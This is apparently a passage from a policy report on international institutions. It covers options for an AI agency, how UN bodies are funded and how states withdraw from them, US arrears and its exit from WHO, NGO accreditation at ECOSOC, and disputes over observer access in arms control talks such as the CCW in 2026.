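A more modest agency could begin with warnings. Following the asteroid network's example, it could settle the thresholds before an emergency, have several centres assess each case independently, and give every government the same notice. Anyone with a good telescope can look for an asteroid, but the evidence of an AI incident usually belongs to the company that caused it, so the agency would depend on national laws that required companies to report.

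### One central body or many specialised ones

If states created an AI agency, they would have to decide how much of AI governance to assign to it. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main trade-offs in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A central body would have more political weight than a dozen small ones. Governments would have fewer meetings to staff, which matters most to poor countries, and states and companies would find it harder to choose whichever forum had the weakest rules. But a central body would be slow to set up and hard to fix if badly designed, and it might have to weaken its rules to attract enough members. Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could do better than the existing patchwork, but getting stuck with a bad one could be worse.

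Biology shows the drawback of dividing governance among several institutions. Biological weapons, outbreaks, engineered organisms in the wild and the screening of DNA orders each fall under a different organisation or treaty. A dangerous experiment can concern all four without any of them seeing all of its risks. The best argument for dividing governance comes from the autonomous weapons talks, where states that wanted binding rules could pursue them outside Geneva. If a single organisation had held the whole subject under a consensus rule, those states would have had no other forum.

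The UN's advisory body on AI considered an agency in 2024 but decided not to recommend one yet. It preferred a panel, a dialogue and a small office to coordinate UN work, and states later created the panel and the dialogue. The Institute for Law and AI's review describes a related option, in which a new institution would steer the AI work of many others without replacing them.

This middle course suits some tasks better than others. AI incidents need one register and one route for warnings, because two competing warning systems would be worse than one. Limits on what developers may build depend mainly on two governments, which can negotiate without waiting for 193 governments to agree on an agency's structure. The asteroid groups already divide their work roughly this way. Any observatory that contributes enough good data can join the warning network, while mission planning is left to the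 agencies that would have to fly the mission. Both groups use the same thresholds.

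## What happens when states leave or stop paying

The two asteroid groups need little money of their own because observatories and space agencies do the work with their existing budgets. An inspectorate or a health agency has salaries to pay, so a large member can seriously damage it just by paying late.

### Dues, gifts and bills for meetings

Assessed contributions are compulsory dues. The UN General Assembly sets each member's share every three years, mainly according to national income, with a ceiling of 22%. Many other bodies use a version of this scale. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) puts the American share at the ceiling, China's at 20% and Japan's at 6.9%. Voluntary contributions are gifts, and most are earmarked for projects the donor chooses.

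Treaties without an organisation behind them, such as the BWC and the CCW, bill their parties small sums for meetings. Of the $348,700 for ten days of talks on autonomous weapons, a state charged 22% would owe about $77,000, and one charged the UN minimum of 0.001% would owe $3.49. But the UN will not hold such a meeting until it has the money. In 2017 the first planned session of the CCW's new expert group on these weapons was cancelled because several states, above all Brazil, had not paid.

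The table gives rounded annual figures for 2025 or 2026.

| Body | Budget per year | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | $2.1 billion | 8,569 in 2025, fewer since | Voluntary contributions, then dues |
| IAEA | Over €400 million | About 2,500 | Dues, plus a voluntary fund for technical help |
| OPCW | Over €80 million | About 500 | Dues |
| UN disarmament office | Roughly $15 million from the regular budget | About 60 regular-budget posts before the 2026 cuts | UN dues, plus gifts for projects |
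| BWC support unit | Roughly $2 million, including the treaty's meetings | 4 | Bills to the parties |

WHO runs health programmes in many countries, so its size says little about how seriously governments take pandemics.

Dues that arrive late can go unspent. OPCW (2025) explains that much of what its accounts call a "cash surplus" is money that arrived too late to spend in the year it was meant for. Members have also held the budget to "zero nominal growth", which keeps it at the same number of euros each year while prices rise. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, the Indian delegation to the OPCW objected that a draft budget provided for only 210 industrial inspections in 2026 instead of the usual 241, a cut of 13%.

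### How a state leaves

Most weapons treaties include an exit clause. A party to the NPT must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, and describe the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and a similar explanation. The UN climate convention requires a year's notice but no explanation. Where a state must give reasons, it can leave even if no one accepts them. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993, suspended it after 89 days, and announced in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. The other parties have never agreed on whether it has left.

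Some founding treaties, including WHO's constitution and the UN Charter, have no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can leave such a treaty if all the other parties consent. Without their consent, it must show that the drafters meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. A state that leaves has no future duties under the treaty but still owes its existing debts.

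### Has the United States left WHO?

The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2025 and announced a year later that it had left. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its lack of independence from its members' political influence. The criticism over COVID-19 has some basis, since WHO's leaders praised China's openness in January 2020 while their staff privately complained of getting too little data. But WHO had no power to make China provide more data, and the American withdrawal does not give it that power.

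Whether the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO) is legally complete depends on a condition Congress set in 1948. Because WHO's constitution has no exit clause, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided that the United States met its financial obligations "in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". The World Health Assembly accepted this unanimously, and no other member has such a right. The United States has given notice but has not paid. Health Policy Watch reports that WHO's director-general put the debt for 2024 and 2025 at $260.6 million.

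Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that the United States is still a member because it has not paid what it owes, which is a condition of leaving. A State Department spokesperson replied, in a statement to Pharmaceutical Technology, that WHO's failures had cost the American economy far more than the country owed. This is a political argument for not paying, and it does not address the wording of the 1948 condition.

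In May 2026 WHO's members agreed without debate to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the country's dues remain unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s*. The decision implies that WHO still considers the United States a member, since an organisation can only suspend the vote of a state that belongs to it. If that is correct, American officials must still follow WHO's rules on reporting outbreaks, which bind its members.

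Argentina gave notice in March 2025 that it was leaving WHO, although it had not reserved a right to leave. Think Global Health reports that Argentina relied on the Vienna Convention's general rules, while WHO's director-general advised that the notice should have no effect. The Assembly took note of the letter and decided that "no further action at this stage is desirable", according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*.

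WHO has left the status of departing states vague before. When seven Soviet-bloc states announced their departure in 1949 and 1950, WHO refused to accept it and listed them as inactive members. They came back a few years later and paid only part of what they owed. A future American government could return in the same way, without joining again.

### The 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 more bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The list in Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes several that deal with catastrophic risk or the law around it:

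- the UN climate convention
- the IPCC, and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES
- the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, founded in the 1990s to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work
- the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments voluntarily report their arms imports and exports
- the International Law Commission, whose drafts became the Vienna Convention

The IAEA, the OPCW, the BWC and the CCW are not on the list. The administration evidently still sees some value in inspecting other countries' weapons programmes, or at least in staying in the forums where states discuss them.

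The order's effect varies by body. For UN entities, it defines withdrawal as ending participation and funding "to the extent permitted by law". The IPCC is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, so the United States can leave only by not participating, and it could return at the next meeting. The climate convention is a treaty, so withdrawal requires written notice and a one-year wait, which a memorandum to American agencies cannot replace. In late October 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the United States as "in the process of withdrawing" from the UN bodies.

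American officials had already skipped the IPCC's February 2025 session in Hangzhou, and NASA had ended a contract for staff who supported one of the panel's three working groups. A group of American universities then took over nominating authors. That August the IPCC named 664 authors from 111 countries, including Americans, for its next assessment. The panel's authors are unpaid, so it could replace a government's nominations quite easily, but replacing the government's money and technical staff is harder.

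### How the UN ran short of cash

In January 2026 António Guterres warned all 193 UN ambassadors of "imminent financial collapse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The UN's regular budget for the year was $3.45 billion, which Human Rights Watch (2026) compares with $50.7 billion for the US State Department. Unpaid American dues were the main cause of the shortage, but China also pays late, and by mid-August only 129 members had paid in full.

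An accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose members owe the UN $100 million and pay $80 million. The UN can spend only the $80 million, so its accounts show $20 million of the approved budget as unspent. The old rule required the UN to return this $20 million as credits against later dues, even to members that had not paid. The next bill would bring in at most $80 million, and if a fifth of that also went unpaid, the UN would receive only $64 million.

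In June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that without the change the UN would have had to give back $420 million in January 2027. He also said the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August.

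The United States then prepared to pay $725 million, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*). It seems to have paid, because its arrears to the regular budget fell by almost exactly that amount, from $2.04 billion in May to $1.31 billion at the end of September. It owed another $2.95 billion for peacekeeping.

A member whose arrears reach two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. A former UN official told Reuters that this would probably happen to the United States in January 2027 without further payments. The penalty does not apply in the Security Council, so the United States would keep its veto.

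### What the UN has cut

In March 2025, Guterres launched UN80, a reform plan to reduce the UN's running costs by merging administrative work, moving posts from New York and Geneva to cheaper cities such as Nairobi, and reviewing overlapping mandates. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* notes that the plan does not directly address the missing payments. By October 2026, the UN Secretariat had lost 3,116 posts, close to a fifth of those in its regular budget, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Guterres proposed cutting spending by a further 1.2% for 2027.

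Legal and disarmament work suffered early. In 2025 the International Law Commission met for five weeks instead of the planned twelve. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has lost part of its grant from the regular budget and is looking for other donors (UNIDIR, 2026). Many delegations use its studies to prepare for weapons talks. Its trustees also discussed working more closely with the UN disarmament office while protecting the institute's independence. Merging the two would save little and might make it harder for the institute to publish findings that embarrass a government.

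WHO's cuts were deeper. Its members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, 21% below the original plan. By 13 March 2026, 2,507 of the 9,457 staff it had at the end of 2024 had left. According to its latest results report, WHO missed about half of the targets for its secretariat's own work. It said that financial pressure had slowed programmes and limited technical support. It might have missed some of those targets anyway, since it also singled out places prone to emergencies.

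### Does a departure ruin a body or free the others?

The events of 2025 and 2026 support parts of two different views. One is that an institution cannot function for long without its largest contributor. The other is that reluctant members hold an institution back, so the rest can do more after those members leave.

The best evidence for the second view is that the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement and approved a 20% rise in dues on 20 May 2025, with the United States absent. By February 2026 WHO had raised about 85% of its two-year core budget, according to UN News (2026), and its director-general, Tedros, credited the higher dues with preventing a much worse crisis. The remaining 15% is around $630 million. Surie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, called the situation "still fragile" but said that WHO had raised most of the money.

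American absence has not made negotiations much easier, however. The annex to the Pandemic Agreement is late mainly because of a dispute between developing countries and other industrialised states, which the American departure did not settle. At the Hangzhou session of the IPCC, the remaining governments could not agree on a timetable. The United States sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025, yet oil producers kept a plan for moving away from fossil fuels out of the final decision. When decisions require consensus, one objector's departure helps only if no other state shares its objection. Where members can vote, they can usually outvote an objector that stays, as they did over the UN's AI panel.

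A state that leaves negotiations can also return to obstruct them. In April 2025 the American delegation left talks on charging ships for their carbon emissions at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. The remaining members voted to approve a draft. In October the Americans returned and threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

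Withdrawal mostly damages the work an institution does between meetings. Conferences can adopt texts without the largest contributor, but the institution still needs money to pay staff such as epidemiologists. The withdrawing state also loses influence. American officials have no part in negotiating the annex on sharing pathogens, although American companies are among the likely makers of the vaccines it covers.

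A state can also withhold money without leaving. In testimony to Congress, *Leveraging US Funding and Influence for Reform in the United Nations*, Schaefer (2026) argued for using American funding to press for reform. Such pressure can work, and the UN probably would not have cut so many posts if members had paid their dues on time. But a cash shortage is a crude way to choose what to cut, because the first posts to go are those that happen to be vacant or easy to end. The leverage also depends on other members believing that payment will follow reform, and they have little reason to believe this of a government that has announced its departure and refuses to pay what it already owes.

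### Who sets the priorities when donors choose

The American withdrawal also exposed WHO's dependence on voluntary contributions, which finance more than 70% of its budget, according to Devex's *WHO secures 60% of base budget for the next two years*. Think Global Health reports that of $2.5 billion in pledges for WHO's programmes, only 8%, or about $200 million, was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme. WHO could move that portion towards whatever its staff thought most urgent.

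The Gates Foundation has for years been among WHO's largest donors, and much of its money has gone to eradicating polio, a goal WHO's members adopted in 1988. Donors mostly decide which of the many goals that governments have approved get carried out. Work on chronic conditions such as heart disease has long been short of money, although these conditions kill far more people than polio. Preparing for a rare pandemic is at a similar disadvantage, because donors can't count the outbreaks it prevents the way they can count vaccinated children.

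Earmarking also creates less obvious risks. In parts of Africa and Asia, money earmarked for polio has paid many of the staff who also look for other outbreaks. As polio funding shrinks, countries can lose their ability to detect a new disease, even if no one intended that.

Private donors can also start projects that governments would not have paid for alone. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, offered the IAEA $50 million for a reserve of low-enriched uranium, so that a country cut off by its suppliers would have less reason to build its own enrichment plant. The offer required governments to contribute another $100 million, which they did. The IAEA's Board approved the plan in 2010, and the reserve opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. The donor proposed the reserve, but states could have refused it and had to commit twice as much money themselves, so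 the IAEA was better protected against donor influence than WHO is when it accepts a grant for a project that no government would miss.

WHO chief Tedros wants dues to cover half of the agency's budget, so that it is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors", as he said in Dawn's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset*. This would give members more say over WHO's priorities, but it would not protect WHO from a large member that refuses to pay. Dues finance the UN's regular budget, and that budget still ran out of cash.

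Lowering the ceiling would address that problem more directly. Sweden's prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested in 1985 that no state should pay more than about a tenth of the UN's budget. At today's shares, a 10% ceiling would cut the American share by 12 percentage points and China's by 10. The other 191 members' combined share would rise from 58% to 80%, increasing their dues by 38% on average. Some of them already struggle to pay, and the richer ones have been cutting their aid budgets.

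## How non-governmental organisations gain access

Most non-governmental organisations (NGOs) have no vote at the UN and too little money to influence it as donors. They need permission from governments to take part in its meetings. Article 71 of the UN Charter lets the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) "make suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs that work in its fields. The Council can also admit purely national groups after consulting the government concerned.

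The current arrangements date from the Council's resolution 1996/31. An applicant must have existed for at least two years and have a democratically adopted constitution. Its money should come mainly from its members, or it must explain why not. The resolution provides for three kinds of consultative status:

| Status | Meant for | Written statements | Speaking to the Council | Proposing agenda items |
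|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Large international groups active in most of the Council's fields | Up to 2,000 words | If the Committee on NGOs recommends it | Yes |
| Special | Groups with expertise in a few fields | Up to 500 words, or 1,500 for the Council's commissions | Only on subjects that no commission covers | No |
| Roster | Groups that can contribute occasionally | Only on invitation | No | No |

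Around 7,000 NGOs now have general, special or roster consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), and nearly all new entrants get special status. Those with general or special status must report on their work every four years.

Consultative status with the UN Economic and Social Council formally covers only the Council and its commissions, which do little on weapons or AI. It is useful elsewhere mainly because holders get passes to UN buildings in New York, Geneva and Vienna, and because many conferences admit them with few further checks. It gives no right to speak in the General Assembly, though the Assembly's First Committee hears NGOs on disarmament in a session set aside for them each autumn.

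### The path of an application

1. The NGO applies to a small UN office, the NGO Branch, by 1 June of the year before it wants a decision.
2. The Branch checks the papers and sends them to the Committee on NGOs. ECOSOC elects its 19 member states for four years, and they normally meet in New York in January and May.
3. Any member may ask the applicant a question. If nobody does, the Committee usually recommends status.
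4. If a member does ask, the applicant can reply in writing or at a daily question hour in New York. An application still open when the session ends waits for the next one, where members can ask something new.
5. The full Council makes the final decision and usually follows the recommendation.

The two-year rule and the June deadline alone make the process slow for a group that works on a new technology. If the group registered in autumn 2024, the first deadline it could meet would be June 2027, and its application would reach the Committee in 2028.

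Questions from members can add many more years to an application. At the opening of the May 2026 session, the vice-chair proposed spending one minute on each new application and two on each deferred one (United Nations, 2026). That is too little time to examine much, but enough for a member to ask another question, and members can do this any number of times. One state can therefore delay an applicant indefinitely without voting against it.

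The best-known victim is the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination. CIVICUS Lens' *The UN NGO Committee* (2026) reports that obstruction by India delayed the network's application for 15 years. The network obtained status in 2022, after campaigners took the case to the full Council. A Philippine group that investigates organised crime has been waiting since January 2018. The Committee had just recommended it in early 2026 when the Philippines, which is not a member, alleged that the group had lost its legal registration. The Committee asked about this, and the application went into its ninth year. The allegation was a fair reason to pause, but it does not explain why the application had already taken eight years.

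Governments defend their questions as due diligence. China wants applicants to respect states' sovereignty and territorial integrity, and India complained in May that some accredited NGOs let outsiders use their place at the UN. Checks are reasonable, since a pass gives its holder access to UN buildings, but they do not require unlimited rounds of questions. In March 2026 the Vienna NGO Committee on Drugs and 125 other groups asked for clear timelines and an end to repetitive questions (VNGOC, 2026). The UN's Committee on NGOs could also vote after a set number of rounds. Some applicants would lose, but they could then ask the full Council to overrule the decision, which is harder to do when the Committee has only delayed.

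### Approval rates in 2026

| Session | New applications | Approved | Deferred applications | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2026 | 237 | 148 (62%) | 381 | 66 (17%) |
| May–June 2026 | 102 | 71 (70%) | 361 | 19 (5%) |

These figures come from the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva NGO that monitors the sessions and campaigns for easier access. ISHR's *UN NGO Committee resumed session* (2026) calls the 5% rate a record low, but it covers only deferred applications. The Committee recommended 90 of all 463 applications, or 19%.

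The official totals match ISHR's. An automatic transcript of the last meeting, published by the United Nations (2026), lists 463 applications, 90 recommendations and 322 deferrals. The Committee also closed 49 applications because the groups had stopped answering. These outcomes add up to 461, and the transcript does not account for the other two applications.

The record is less dramatic than it sounds. At the equivalent session in 2025, the Committee approved 7.3% of deferred applications (ISHR, 2025). That works out at 26 groups, only seven more than in 2026. The January session had also approved 66 deferred applicants less than four months earlier, presumably the easier cases.

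Even so, a group that is deferred at its first session faces a long wait. If every deferred applicant had a 17% chance of success each January and a 5% chance each May, about 78% would still be waiting after a year and 48% after three. In reality the chances are unequal. A group that no government objects to may need only one more session, while one that works on human rights in China or India may never succeed.

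China, India and Pakistan asked more than half of the questions in May. Other states also use this tactic. The United States accounted for nearly half of the deferrals in mid-2025, although it asked nothing at the following session. Pakistan leaves the Committee at the end of 2026, but China and India stay until 2030. Democracy Without Borders points out that Freedom House, an American research group, rates only five of the 19 incoming members as "free".

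The UN's shortage of cash also causes delays. The NGO Branch has fewer staff, and it put only 102 new applications before the Committee in May, compared with 258 a year earlier. Its chief warned in early 2026 that the Branch might eventually be unable to support the Committee at all.

### How groups lose their status

Most NGOs that lose their status do so because they fail to file required paperwork. In May 2026 the Committee was due to suspend 340 organisations that had not filed their four-yearly reports, and to withdraw status from another 148 that still had not filed them after an earlier suspension.

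Two cases in January were more contentious. HPA Center's *UN NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups* (2026) reproduces ISHR's account of them. Algeria asked the Committee to withdraw the status of Il Cenacolo, an Italian group, and to suspend for a year that of CIRAC, a Geneva-based African human rights group. Algeria alleged that Il Cenacolo was not on Italy's register of NGOs and had made politically motivated statements at the Human Rights Council, and that CIRAC had sold passes to UN grounds.

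The groups had four days to answer. CIRAC's reply arrived in French on the morning of the decision, and Switzerland asked for a delay so that members could read a translation. Israel, Costa Rica and the United Kingdom also wanted more time. The Committee went ahead on 30 January and backed Algeria by 11 votes to four, with Georgia abstaining. This was a recommendation, which ECOSOC could still reject.

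Selling passes would be a good reason to suspend a group, but the haste matters because nobody outside the Committee can easily tell whether CIRAC did it. Andrew Sigley, the British diplomat who had chaired the January session, argued in May for reasonable deadlines and open consideration of evidence. Algeria, whose motion had prompted the complaint, then asked the Committee to clarify what due process requires.

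### Access rules in ten forums

Each treaty conference or organisation has its own rules on observers, who may attend meetings but take no part in decisions. The table summarises the usual practice for NGOs, though a particular meeting can change it.

| Forum | Who gets in | Who may speak | Who sees drafts | Who can keep groups out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Groups that register as observers | Observers, after states | Many drafts go online; the last bargaining is closed | Any party, by refusing the agenda or rules |
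| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Groups that register | NGOs, in an informal session | Published papers only | Any party, when the meeting settles attendance |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conferences | Groups that register, for open meetings | NGOs, in a session set aside for them | Official documents; not texts in closed drafting groups | The parties, when they agree the rules |
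| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) | Relevant NGOs, which the treaty tells its parties to invite | NGOs, in the debates | Draft declarations appear as conference papers | The parties, within the limits of the treaty |
| Conference on Disarmament | Visitors to the public gallery | Normally no NGO | Published papers only | Any member |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Invited groups, at the General Conference; Board meetings are closed | NGOs rarely; they mostly hold side events | Board papers are restricted | Member states, which decide whom to invite |
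| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Groups on a list that each conference approves | Listed groups, in a set slot | Published papers; council meetings are closed | Members, when they approve the list |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | Groups in "official relations" | These groups, briefly, after states | Assembly papers are public; treaty drafting is mostly closed | The Executive Board, which grants the status |
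| UN climate talks | Any qualified body that applies | Nine constituencies, such as business and youth, if time allows | Most drafts go online; small drafting groups may be closed | One third of the parties present |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Companies, researchers and NGOs as well as governments | Invited speakers from all of these | The co-chairs write the summary after taking comments | The General Assembly, when it sets the terms |

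Standards committees have a separate system, in which NGOs apply for liaison status.

The last column matters most to a group that some government dislikes, because lenient speaking rules are little use to a group that a single state can exclude. Under the climate convention, an NGO qualified in the subject can attend unless at least a third of the parties present object. If all 198 parties are present, that means 66 objections. In several of the arms control forums, a single objection is enough to exclude a group.

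Strict rules do not always cause trouble. The BWC's working group dealt with observers' attendance quickly when it opened its December 2025 session, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The parties to the cluster munitions treaty went further and named the Cluster Munition Coalition in their rules of procedure, published by the United Nations. They depend on campaigners to monitor the ban, so they had a practical reason to guarantee the coalition a seat.

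### The "no objection" rule in the cyber security talks

The UN's talks on cyber security show how one state's objection works in practice. From 2021 to 2025 a working group open to every UN member discussed how states should behave in cyberspace. After a long dispute, governments agreed on the following terms in April 2022:

1. An NGO with consultative status tells the secretariat that it wants to attend, and can do so.
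2. Any other organisation, including a company, applies with details of its work.
3. The secretariat sends the list of these applicants to all member states.
4. If any state objects to an applicant, that applicant stays out. The state need not give its reasons in public.

Russia and Ukraine together blocked 32 applicants that July. Russia made most of the objections, while Ukraine objected to a handful of Russian organisations. The organisations Russia blocked included Microsoft, which had recently been helping Ukraine defend its networks and had direct knowledge of the attacks that governments were discussing.

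The rule gives the Committee on NGOs more power than its formal role suggests. A group with consultative status can avoid the objection stage, but a group that the Committee has deferred can still face objections. A government can therefore block a group twice, first by asking questions in New York and then by objecting to its application elsewhere.

The rule may have been necessary in 2022 to get suspicious governments to admit anyone at all, when the alternative was further deadlock over procedure. This is a weaker argument for secrecy, since a state that had to explain its objection publicly could still object.

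Governments kept the rule for the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that replaced the working group. At its first meeting, on 30 March 2026, the Mechanism elected Egriselda López, co-chair of the first AI Dialogue, to lead it (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, was among the speakers at the second meeting (Digital Watch, *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*). The chamber has its own observer seat in the General Assembly, as very few private organisations do.

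### Russia's objection to observers in the CCW

Russia's dispute over observers in the CCW had gone on for three years before it disrupted the review conference of November 2026. At the parties' annual meeting in 2023, Russia said observers should speak only informally, outside the official proceedings. The chair proposed several compromises over a full day, and Russia accepted none. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that the whole meeting then took place informally. On the last day, observers had to leave the room while states drafted the report and the new mandate on autonomous weapons.

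In 2024 Russia set out more detailed terms. Each NGO could speak once, after states had finished discussing every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) lists Austria, Japan, Peru and the United States among the states that refused. Austria pointed out that a party could already raise a point of order against a statement it thought out of place. The meeting again went ahead informally, although observers did speak.

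Varella and Acheson write for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme run by an NGO that the restrictions would affect. Their account of Russia's terms is still reliable because they quote what the delegation said in open session.

By 2026 the main target was the European Union, which is an observer although its 27 member states are all parties. It has attended since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons*, reports on two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November, about explosive remnants of war and mines. Russia complained there that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer". It would approve the agendas only on these conditions:

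- All observers would speak in one segment at the end of the day.
- They would speak "in a non-politicised manner".
- If any party reported a breach, the whole segment would stop.

Ireland, speaking as holder of the EU presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany argued that this would take over the powers of the conference president. The United States also objected, although it shared Russia's opposition to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Neither meeting adopted an agenda.

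Diplomats failed to find a compromise over the weekend. When the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia blocked its agenda too, in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a dispute over observer rights. The other parties could not outvote Russia, so they carried on informally and negotiated the mandate behind closed doors. They could still adopt a final document on the Saturday, because consensus on a text does not require an agenda.

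Russia probably wanted to silence the EU, because it had made the same demand at the meetings on mines and explosive remnants, where no treaty mandate on autonomous weapons was at stake. It may also have welcomed the delay as a way to prevent a debate on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that Russia raised procedural objections while also arguing that existing law was sufficient.

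The demand made little sense as a way of avoiding criticism, since any of the 27 EU governments, as a party, could read out the same condemnation. The conditions would have hurt NGOs and the Red Cross more, because they have no other way to speak.

The other states were probably right to refuse Russia's terms, though this is harder to judge. The terms would have guaranteed NGOs a speaking slot, if a poor one, in an official meeting. Without an agreement, NGOs had no official meeting to speak in and had to learn about the closed sessions from friendly delegates, in the week when the text on autonomous weapons was being settled. But the third condition would have let any party end the segment by complaining about one speaker, and it could have carried over to every later meeting.

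### The separate standing of the Red Cross committee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a private association under Swiss law, but governments do not treat it as an ordinary NGO. The Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined, give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. The ICRC has been an observer in the General Assembly since 1990, and many states have granted it immunities similar to those of an international organisation. It does not need consultative status, so its access does not depend on the Committee on NGOs.

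The ICRC also has a standing distinct from that of NGOs in weapons talks. It convened the expert meetings of 1974 and 1976 that prepared the ground for the CCW. The rules of procedure for the conference that negotiated the convention had separate rules for the ICRC and NGOs. The TPNW also names the ICRC among the organisations that its parties must invite to their meetings.

The ICRC's separate standing did not protect it in the CCW. Russia's objection in 2023 and the conditions of November 2026 both covered all observers, including the ICRC. The ICRC usually avoids publicly blaming one side in a war, so it would have had less trouble than the EU with a ban on "politicised" statements. But it would still have lost the chance to comment on a legal point while states were discussing it, when its expertise is most useful.

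### How far organisations have opened up since 1950

These disputes run against a long trend towards greater access. Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito and colleagues (2014) coded the formal access rules of 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They counted companies and foundations as well as NGOs. Access grew substantially in every region and policy field, though security bodies remained among the most closed.

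Statistical tests by Tallberg and colleagues pointed to three main influences on access. States opened a body when they needed something outsiders could supply, such as expertise or help with monitoring, and when more of its members were democracies. They kept it closed when its work touched on their sovereignty. Tallberg and colleagues also found that earlier studies had exaggerated the influence of a general belief in participation, because researchers had mostly picked organisations already known to be open.

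This fits the differences in the table fairly well. Climate negotiators need outside data and admit thousands of observers, while the Conference on Disarmament deals with states' own arsenals and keeps NGOs in the gallery. But the data end in 2010 and cover only written rules. The CCW's rules on observers did not change between 2022 and 2026, so the same method would rate it as equally open throughout that period.

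### Visas, travel costs and closed rooms

NGO representatives who have permission to attend a meeting may still be unable to travel to it. The UN's 1947 agreement with the United States bars American authorities from impeding travel to the New York headquarters by representatives of NGOs with consultative status, but other NGOs lack this protection. Even protected representatives can miss a meeting because their visa arrives too late, and applicants from poorer countries often have to travel to another city or country for an interview. Meetings in Geneva and Vienna require a European visa instead.

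Cost is a more constant obstacle. If a week in Geneva, including a flight from Nairobi, costs $3,000, then sending one person to both sessions on autonomous weapons in 2027 and the annual meeting that November would cost $9,000, before salary. Large Western NGOs with an office in Geneva avoid these travel costs. The Committee on NGOs also holds its question hour only in person in New York, so applicants must pay to travel there for up to ten minutes with its members. The hour scheduled for 5 February 2026 did not take place because the Committee had adjourned early.

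Video could remove much of this cost, but it also costs money. The UN's economic and social department paid for the webcast of the Committee's May session as a one-time exception. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons used a cheaper method on 28 January 2026, when he consulted observers online about his draft.

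Human Rights Watch complained in 2024 that the chair was meeting states and observers separately. NGOs could comment on the text, but they could not hear which governments objected to it or answer their arguments. Joint meetings are possible when governments are not negotiating. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes how states and NGOs discussed military AI together in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, the first such gathering under the UN.

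A few NGO experts attend closed negotiations by joining a government's delegation as advisers. They can see drafts as they change and explain technical points to the delegation's diplomats. In return, they normally have to keep the discussions confidential and avoid publicly criticising the government that brought them, so the arrangement suits specialists better than campaigners.

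## How much influence non-governmental organisations have

NGO advisers may change nothing even when they sit on a government's delegation. *The influence of academics as insider-nongovernmental actors* (Rietig, 2011) reports that about 20,000 members of civil society took part in the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. But heads of state set aside the long text their diplomats had prepared, and a small group of states wrote the Copenhagen Accord instead.

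### What counts as influence

An NGO has influence if the outcome differs from what would have happened without it. This is a harder test than access (permission to take part), activity (what the group does when it takes part) or agreement (an outcome the group likes). Andresen and Gulbrandsen, who studied environmental groups and climate policy, noted that earlier research had often confused influence with access, activities or resources.

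Agreement between an NGO's requests and the final text is easy to mistake for influence. Suppose an NGO asks for ten changes to a draft and six appear in the final text. If large delegations already wanted five of those six, the NGO can claim credit for at most one. An NGO can also have influence without getting the changes it wanted, because the text might have been weaker without its resistance.

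### Seven ways to affect a negotiation

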